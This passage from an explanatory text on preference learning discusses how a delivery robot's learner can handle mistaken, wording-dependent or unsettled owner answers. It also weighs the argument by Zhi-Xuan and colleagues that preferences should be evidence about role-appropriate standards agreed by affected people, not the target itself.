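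Any method that learns from comparisons already assumes something about how people's answers relate to their preferences. Sachdev's learner treats each answer as correct, while the Bradley-Terry formula assumes that people choose the better option more often than not. Both assumptions rule out an owner who always answers backwards, but neither identifies an owner who consistently underestimates how bad a rare injury would be, because that error produces the same answers as a low weight on safety.

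Showing the owner the learned rules can help. If a rule lets the robot accept an injury to save a few minutes, the owner can say whether they intended that. This works only if the designer trusts that considered answer more than the owner's original choices. That is again a normative assumption, but most owners would accept it.

Mistakes can also depend on how a question is worded. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several well-documented effects, including framing (describing the same option differently changes the choice) and anchoring (an irrelevant number influences a judgement). Repeating the same questions catches only some of these mistakes. If an owner answers them again a week later and gives the same answer 90% of the time, independent slips in about 5% of answers would explain the disagreement. But if the wording pushes the owner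 the same way both times, the answers match and the mistake goes unnoticed. The second round should therefore describe the same worlds in different words, for example "nine deliveries in ten arrive intact" instead of "one in ten arrives broken".

When a person's answer changes with the wording of the question, they may lack a settled preference rather than be mistaken about one. For example, someone choosing between tea and coffee may have no preference until the question brings a particular cup to mind. In that case the learner should leave the pair unranked, because averaging more answers would only measure the effect of the questions.

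### Preferences as evidence or as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating preferences as basic. They argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and that a ranking leaves most of these out. Suppose two owners want the robot to be late after an accident, one because she cares about the injured person and the other because he is afraid of being sued. They rank all eight worlds the same way, but they would disagree about an accident that nobody witnessed. A learner given their reasons could predict that disagreement.

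They also doubt that satisfying preferences is the right aim, even for a single user, because preferences change and can conflict from one context to another. They propose aligning each AI system with standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and having the people affected agree on those standards. This matters for the delivery robot because a learner could perfectly reproduce the preferences of an owner who doesn't mind if the robot knocks people over, without ever asking the people in the corridor about theirs.

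A defender of preferences can accept much of this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that proponents already recognise that preferences change, can be antisocial and are hard to combine. Some of the criticism applies to numerical scores and not to preference theories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that utility functions assume complete preferences, and they list CP-nets among the alternatives because CP-nets can leave some pairs unranked. They also accept learning a reward function for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value against another, and delivering parcels is mostly such a task.

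The stronger defence is that standards need interpreting too, as Clifford and colleagues found with written principles. People will have to judge particular cases to find out what "a good delivery robot" means in practice, and those judgements are comparisons. Comparisons also allow a test on held-out cases, which isn't possible with an agreed standard until somebody applies it. This supports using comparisons to make a standard precise, but it doesn't show that whatever the owner prefers is acceptable.

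The two positions lead to different questionnaires. If the owner's preferences are the target, the question is "Which of these do you prefer?", and only the owner needs to answer. If those preferences are evidence about a standard, the question is "Which of these should a delivery robot do?", and the raters should include residents and others who share the corridor. The raters should also give reasons, and where they disagree, the designer should bring them together instead of averaging their answers. Each answer will take longer, so there will be fewer comparisons.

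The same person can answer the two questions differently. They may want their own parcel first but agree that the robot should wait its turn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise current practice for mixing the two kinds of judgement, so a data set should record them in separate columns. The first question is enough for a choice between a late parcel and a broken one, because the owner bears the loss either way. The designer needs the second question for anything that affects f1.
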